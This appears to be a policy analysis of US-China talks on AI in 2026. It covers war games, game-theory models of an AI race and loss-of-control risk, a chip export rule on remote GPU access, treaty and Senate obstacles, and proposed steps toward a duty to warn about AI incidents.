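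The scenario is one of nine in a series about crises involving artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. RAND's Rich Girven counts 52 sessions, played by policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. Each session lasts two hours, and the total of more than 1,400 player hours works out at about 13 people a session. Two hours is long enough to show how a group argues about blame, but too short to show what happens on a second night, when the duty officers are tired and the other side has missed a deadline.

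In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran a war game on cyberattacks for members of Congress from both parties. Defense One (2026) reported that the scenario began with a huge Chinese military exercise around Taiwan in the summer of 2027, which left American officials unsure whether Beijing meant to coerce, blockade or invade the island. The 95% starting belief from the calculation above would apply to an AI accident in such a week.

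Planning for real incidents seems to lag behind the games. The Future Society (2026), a policy organisation, similarly concluded from a roundtable in Athens that people detect AI incidents too late and that the capacity to respond "exists on paper only".

No published exercise appears to have tested a working AI channel with Americans at one end and Chinese at the other. The unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua could try one first, since it had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). There is some interest in structured talks on both sides. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, came back from meetings in China convinced there was a basis for a dialogue about losing control of AI.

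The organisers could put the two teams in separate rooms and, at the start of each run, give one of them a secret card showing whether the intrusion was an accident or was ordered by that team's own government. The other team would see only the messages and would estimate the chance of an attack every hour. After 30 or 40 runs, the organisers would know how often honest teams sent evidence in time and how often lying teams were believed, and could begin to replace the invented 90%, 30% and 5% with measured figures.

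## Why the talks have produced few binding commitments

As far as the public record shows, the United States and China had made no AI commitments to each other by 4 December 2026 that were binding under international law. They had accepted neither limits on AI nor a duty to warn each other about it. An explanation has to cover both, and the missing duty is harder to explain. A limit would require each government to give up some of its technology, whereas a duty to warn would require little of either. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted such a duty for nuclear accidents in 1971, during an arms race.

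### Two small games

The most common explanation is that the two countries are in a race and neither can risk slowing down. A simple game shows when that is true. Suppose each government either races or holds back, for example by keeping its strongest models out of use until testers show that people can stop them. Points measure how good each outcome is for a government.

| Choices | If racing alone yields 3 | If racing alone yields 5 |
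|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
| One holds back, the other races | 0 for holding back, 3 for racing | 0 for holding back, 5 for racing |

When racing alone yields 3, a government does best by doing whatever its rival does. Holding back beats racing against a restrained rival (4 against 3), and racing beats holding back against a racing one (2 against 0). The choice depends on *p*, the chance that the rival will hold back. Holding back is better on average when

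$$4p > 3p + 2(1-p), \quad \text{so} \quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

If a government sees a 60% chance that its rival will hold back, holding back is worth an expected 2.4 points and racing 2.6. At 70%, holding back becomes the better choice, at 2.8 points against 2.7. Theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, and diplomats can help by making each side think the other is more likely to hold back.

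When racing alone yields 5, the governments face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. Trust alone doesn't solve it, because even a government certain of its rival's restraint would get 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred 4.

Researchers disagree about how much a government would gain by racing alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the gain is small, because an AI powerful enough to defeat any army would give rivals a reason to attack its data centres before it was finished. The AI might also escape its makers' control, or let whoever commanded it seize power at home. In the paper's illustrative game, each side gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 2 if it races alone. With those numbers, holding back is the better choice if the chance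 that the rival will do the same is more than one in nine. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also concludes that the race is a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating if the other does too.

Fear of disaster does not always lead to restraint. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the American government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. The research institute RAND has published work on both possibilities. The title of *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, refers to a game in which each side gains by not cooperating, even though both would do better if they cooperated. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General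 Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding shared dangers to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

### How bad would losing control have to be?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) worked out what could move two countries from one game to the other. In their model, each country either pauses work on superintelligence or races towards it. Racing improves a country's chance of winning but brings a 15% risk of a disastrous loss of control if it wins. *C* is the harm from that disaster divided by the value of winning safely, so *C* = 2 means the harm would be twice as large as the value.

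Take two equally capable countries competing for a prize that goes entirely to the winner. With the researchers' lower setting for technological uncertainty, 0.1, their formulas give two thresholds:

$$\text{Pause if the rival pauses: } C \geq \frac{1}{0.15}\,(1-e^{-1.5})(0.5) - 1 \approx 1.6$$

$$\text{Pause even if the rival races: } C \geq \frac{0.85}{0.15}\,(e^{1.5}-1)(0.5) - 1 \approx 8.9$$

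The 1.5 is the boost from racing (0.15 divided by 0.1), and the 0.5 is each country's chance of winning from an equal start. Below 1.6, both countries race, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each country pauses only if it expects the other to pause, as in the stag hunt. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. If the loser kept 30% of the prize, the lower threshold would fall to about 0.8, and doubling the uncertainty would have nearly the same effect.

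When one country is ahead in the model, the leader may be willing to pause because it expects to win anyway, while the pursuer keeps racing because it sees a small chance to overtake. In 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing is offering limits, whereas in this case Washington would be asking for them and Beijing would be refusing. This suggests that the Trump administration either thinks losing control of AI would do fairly little harm or does not consider its lead safe.

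The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. It treats each country as one rational player making a single choice, although it says that elections and internal rivalries matter. It is mainly useful for showing what a government would have to believe for a pause to make sense.

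### Which game officials think they are in

Officials rarely discuss payoffs, so observers have to infer their beliefs from what they say and do. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, but that the agreement to involve people in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". He apparently treats AI development as a prisoner's dilemma and some military uses as a problem that trust can solve.

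According to the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026), Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks Beijing also sees a race and worries more about falling further behind America than about terrorists or criminals with dangerous models. In September, a Chinese spokesperson complained that pacing AI would be unfair to China, which is consistent with his view.

The race to develop AI therefore explains fairly well why the talks have produced no limits on development, but it doesn't explain why they have produced no duty to warn of accidents. A government that reports an accident can go on developing AI as fast as before.

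Fear of losing control of AI and political pressure at home could change how officials see the race. Roussel and colleagues think this fear is growing among governments, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes founded since 2023. The incidents of 2026 ought to have strengthened it and probably helped to produce the plan for an incident channel, but Trump still said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails. Pressure at home may grow. VOA reported that after Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November about losing control, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

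Better monitoring could change the game itself. Suppose racing alone yields 5, but each government holds back only as long as its rival does. A government that cheats gets the 5-point outcome until its rival notices, and then both race. Averaged over the whole period, the points look like this:

| Time before the rival notices | Cheating government | Cheated government | Holding back pays if the rival's restraint is |
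|---|---|---|---|
| The whole period | 5 | 0 | Never enough |
| Half of it | 3.5 | 1 | More than 67% likely |
| A quarter of it | 2.75 | 1.5 | More than 29% likely |

Quick detection of cheating, even if imperfect, turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But this assumes that the cheated government can still catch up. If a lead of a few months were decisive, detecting the cheating after one month might be too late.

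### The chip rule of November 2026

The race has damaged the talks most obviously over chips. The United States had long restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same computing power from data centres in other countries. In mid-November the Commerce Department moved to stop these rentals.

The department filed its rule on 16 November and put it into force on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Under the rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units on the official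 scale of chip performance. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200s, the best AI chips that Chinese buyers can get under licence. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad, and it adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets that unusual wording as a sign of a split within the administration. Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, therefore runs one of the departments behind the new restriction.

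The day after the filing, China's Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The chip dispute evidently didn't stop the leaders from making general promises, since the Chinese readout from Shenzhen two days later included a pledge of more cooperation on AI.

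Limits on frontier AI are hard to negotiate because many proposals rely on counting or capping computing power, of which the United States has far more than China. Under a cap, China would have to accept a gap that American export rules help to maintain. It would also have to declare its chips to a government that is trying to cut off its supply.

Washington could offer chips in return for a limit on AI, but influential Americans oppose the idea. Third Way's *Will Trump Give Away the Farm in Beijing?* says access to technology should not be negotiable. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, wants narrow talks alongside maximum pressure through export controls, because he thinks only such pressure can change Beijing's calculations. If Washington refuses to trade chips, it has little else to offer that Beijing wants as much.

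The dispute may also give Beijing a reason to keep talking. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Chinese officials blame divisions within the administration for the latest curbs and want to preserve the relationship with Trump himself.

### Who each side blames

American critics say China comes to the talks for the wrong reasons. McGuire wrote before the Beijing summit in May that China would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. An opinion piece in Townhall says that the Geneva talks of 2024 "produced nothing because there was no leverage". Critics also doubt that Beijing keeps its word. The CNAS (2026) commentary on the May summit supports talks but cites China's poor compliance with earlier deals, including the 2015 promise on commercial cybertheft.

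In the Chinese account, Washington talks about shared safety while trying to keep China behind. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* reports that the Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings. In the same article, Chen Hong of East China Normal University blamed domestic political pressure and power struggles between American departments. If he is right, Beijing can't rely on any one American official's promises.

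Both accounts are open to doubt. US chip controls began in 2022, but they did not bring China back for a second round after Geneva. The talks revived in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments. This suggests that fear of a dangerous model did more to revive the talks than export controls did, although an advocate of pressure could reply that Mythos was itself a form of leverage. China's accusation is hard to assess because the Commerce Ministry did not say which promise the chip rule had broken. The AI clauses published in September don't mention chips.

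Neither China nor the United States has a clean record of keeping its commitments. The evidence on the 2015 cyber promise is mixed, because Chinese intrusions were already falling before it, so its effect is hard to judge. Third Way points out that Trump has threatened new tariffs after reaching deals, which damages the US reputation for keeping its word.

Yet mistrust has not stopped the two governments from making trade deals. The Heritage Foundation (2026) describes many of the commitments made in Busan in 2025 as reversible and time-bound. Such terms suit governments that expect to be cheated, because if one side breaks the deal, the other can quickly restore its tariffs. A limit on AI is harder to reverse, because a country that paused development for a year while its rival raced ahead could resume work but not recover the lost time.

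### Aims, expertise and unrelated quarrels

The two sides set out different aims before November, which would complicate a broad agreement. But those differences do not explain why there is no duty to warn, because the Chinese state-media list included consequences for failing to report, which is more than Washington has publicly proposed.

Unequal expertise probably slows the talks without making agreement impossible. In Geneva, American officials who worked on AI safety met a Chinese delegation led by diplomats. In 2026 the imbalance matters less at the top, because Bessent, a former hedge fund manager, and He Lifeng, an economist, both depend on technical staff. The Soviet Union had a worse problem in the strategic arms talks that began in 1969, where a Soviet general asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians. The United States and the Soviet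 Union still signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972.

Disputes over Taiwan can halt talks between China and the United States on other subjects. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China suspended talks on climate change along with its military contacts. In July 2024 it suspended consultations with Washington on arms control and non-proliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan. This suspension came two months after the Geneva meeting on AI and may be one reason there was no second round, although neither government has said so. Xi still agreed to the Lima statement that November. Beijing apparently makes exceptions when Xi wants them, which helps explain why the two governments have made progress on AI at summits while working-level talks have lapsed.

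Trade has both helped and hindered the AI talks. It brought the presidents together three times in 2026, and AI came up each time. But it also takes up the time of the negotiators who handle AI. The trade truce expires on 10 January, and a Chinese official who expects another tariff fight in the new year has little reason to accept a permanent obligation in December.

The change of government in Washington is the best explanation for the two-year gap in the talks, but it doesn't explain the slow progress since May 2026, when both leaders were already in office. The November rule formally rescinded a Biden-era plan for controlling AI chip exports worldwide. Trump has two years left in office, and Beijing may wonder whether his successor will keep his promises.

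### Inspection and the Senate

Countries rarely agree to limit arms, even though arms cost them all money. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman use, attribute this to the difficulty of inspection. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but not so much that they learn how to defeat the country they are inspecting. This balance is especially hard to find with software. Katzke and Futerman think it would be easier to find for the very largest AI projects, as long as developers can't spread the work over many smaller sites.

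Inspection matters far less for a duty to warn, because a country harmed by an AI agent would often discover later that its rival had known of the danger and said nothing. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents worked without inspectors, though the Soviet Union complained after the false alarm of 1979.

Under the US Constitution, two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can block one. In 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty banning all nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48. It approved New START in 2010 by 71 to 26 and has approved no major nuclear arms treaty since. A treaty with China on AI would face senators who are now trying to tighten chip controls, and Democrats are already signalling they will push for more controls in the new Congress, an analyst told The Straits Times.

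No president has sent the Senate an AI treaty with China. The two-thirds vote a treaty needs may discourage presidents from trying, but they can make some binding agreements without one. The United States did so with the 1963 hotline, the 1971 accident agreement and the 1972 rules for ships. A 1961 law bars the president from committing the country to limit its armed forces or weapons in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. An agreement to report AI incidents would probably not do that. The two-thirds rule therefore helps explain why there are no limits, but it doesn't explain why there is no binding duty to warn.

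A simpler explanation for the missing duty to warn about incidents is that neither government is ready to carry it out. Neither has a complete system for learning about incidents from its own companies, and neither has publicly named an office to send the warnings. If they made a binding promise now, they could break it before they had worked out how to comply.

### Does a promise need to be binding?

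Political commitments can work quickly. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. Within a year, the two sides had pulled back thousands of warheads without a treaty. By contrast, the START treaty, which cut long-range weapons, did not enter into force until 1994, 12 years after talks began.

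AI can change a great deal in twelve years. The public first used ChatGPT in November 2022, only four years before the Shenzhen meeting, and a treaty written then might not have covered AI agents at all. Negotiators might define dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, and engineers might then find a way to train such models with less computing power before the senators voted. Leaders can, by contrast, update a political text at their next meeting.

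A treaty can shape behaviour even if it never takes effect. Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in 1979, but Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The Senate never approved the treaty, yet the two countries largely kept to its limits until Reagan abandoned them in 1986. Each country could count much of the other's arsenal by satellite, but software is harder to track.

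Binding agreements can also end. The United States withdrew from its treaty with Moscow on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating it. In 2018, Trump had abandoned the Iran nuclear deal, a written political commitment that China had also joined. Chinese negotiators might reasonably conclude that an American signature guarantees little, whether it is on a treaty or a political commitment.

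The objection to political commitments is strongest when nobody has written them down. In February 1990 the US secretary of state, James Baker, spoke to Gorbachev about NATO not moving an inch to the east. The governments never put this in a treaty, and they have argued ever since about what he promised and whether it covered anything beyond Germany. The Shenzhen understanding could lead to a similar argument, because Bessent's claim goes further than Xinhua's version. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints both. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance.

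A written text would solve part of that problem even if it were not binding, since China could hardly deny words it had published itself. But the text would still have to describe something the other side can verify. In 1998 Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that their countries would not aim nuclear missiles at each other. The promise changed little because crews can retarget a missile quickly and neither side could check whether the other had complied.

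A precise political agreement to warn other governments would probably achieve most of what a binding one would. Governments usually fail to warn because they don't know about the danger, can't decide or would rather not admit fault, and international law provides few ways to punish them for it. A binding agreement would matter more for a burdensome limit, because legislatures could then write the limit into domestic law and companies would have to obey it.

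### How far the relationship can go

McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the current US-China relationship allows, VOA reported. The Shenzhen meeting fits that view, since it produced no written advance on AI. But one meeting is weak evidence, and the two governments had only just restarted their talks in September.

McGuire also thinks dialogue can help each government understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. Chow reports that former US officials believe even talks held only for the sake of talking would further American national security. CNAS adds that diplomacy lets Washington explain how it would respond to specific behaviour, which can strengthen deterrence. These are good reasons to hold talks, but they suggest that American officials could be satisfied without any agreement.

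### Next steps, from easiest to hardest

The two governments could publish the Shenzhen understanding in matching written statements, as they nearly did after Lima. This is the easiest step because, if Bessent's account is right, the presidents have already agreed on the substance. Beijing would have to mention its armed forces, and Washington would have to choose among Bessent's three versions. If China refused, outsiders would have reason to doubt that the understanding went as far as Bessent said. CNAS suggests that the governments could instead start from the American-led principles on military AI, which 54 other countries support, and their militaries could then develop these in detail.

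**Agreed definitions.** Officials would next need to agree on what counts as an AI incident or a major military action. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends establishing a way to define urgent safety concerns. Definitions are harder to agree on than a general text because each one determines whether real systems and events are covered. The two sides could start by sorting ten hypothetical incidents into those they would report and those they wouldn't. Their disagreements would show where the definition needed work.

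Regular meetings are harder to sustain than a single one because they have to continue when relations are bad. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer (2026) acknowledges that earlier dialogues failed but thinks a new one between the United States and China could be different. He proposes starting with how to test models for extreme risks. Such tests are immature in both countries, so each has something to learn, and models change after release, so a single exchange would soon be out of date. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a conversation about how each country sees the risks is the "low-hanging fruit". Fixed dates would help, perhaps every three months, whether or not the presidents were meeting. The first real test would be whether a session took place on time after a new chip rule or an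 arms sale to Taiwan.

Under a notification agreement, the governments would accept a duty to notify each other, with a threshold, a deadline and named offices. They could begin with a political text and make it binding once both had domestic reporting rules. In 2009 China and Russia agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, and they extended the agreement in 2020. This precedent shows that China can accept a duty to share sensitive military information with another nuclear power, although its relations with Russia were far better than its relations with the United States are now.

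*Tech insiders are building bunkers*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece published before the September summit, called on Trump and Xi to secure a strong agreement to end reckless competition. A treaty limiting AI development would have to overcome nearly every obstacle, including the AI race, the chip dispute, the difficulty of inspection and a Senate in which 34 members can block ratification. A narrower treaty might ban AI from transmitting nuclear launch orders. It would not require either side to give up a weapon it is known to want, and inspectors could examine physical switches instead of software. It would still need two-thirds of the Senate, but senators from both parties have already supported keeping people in charge of nuclear decisions.
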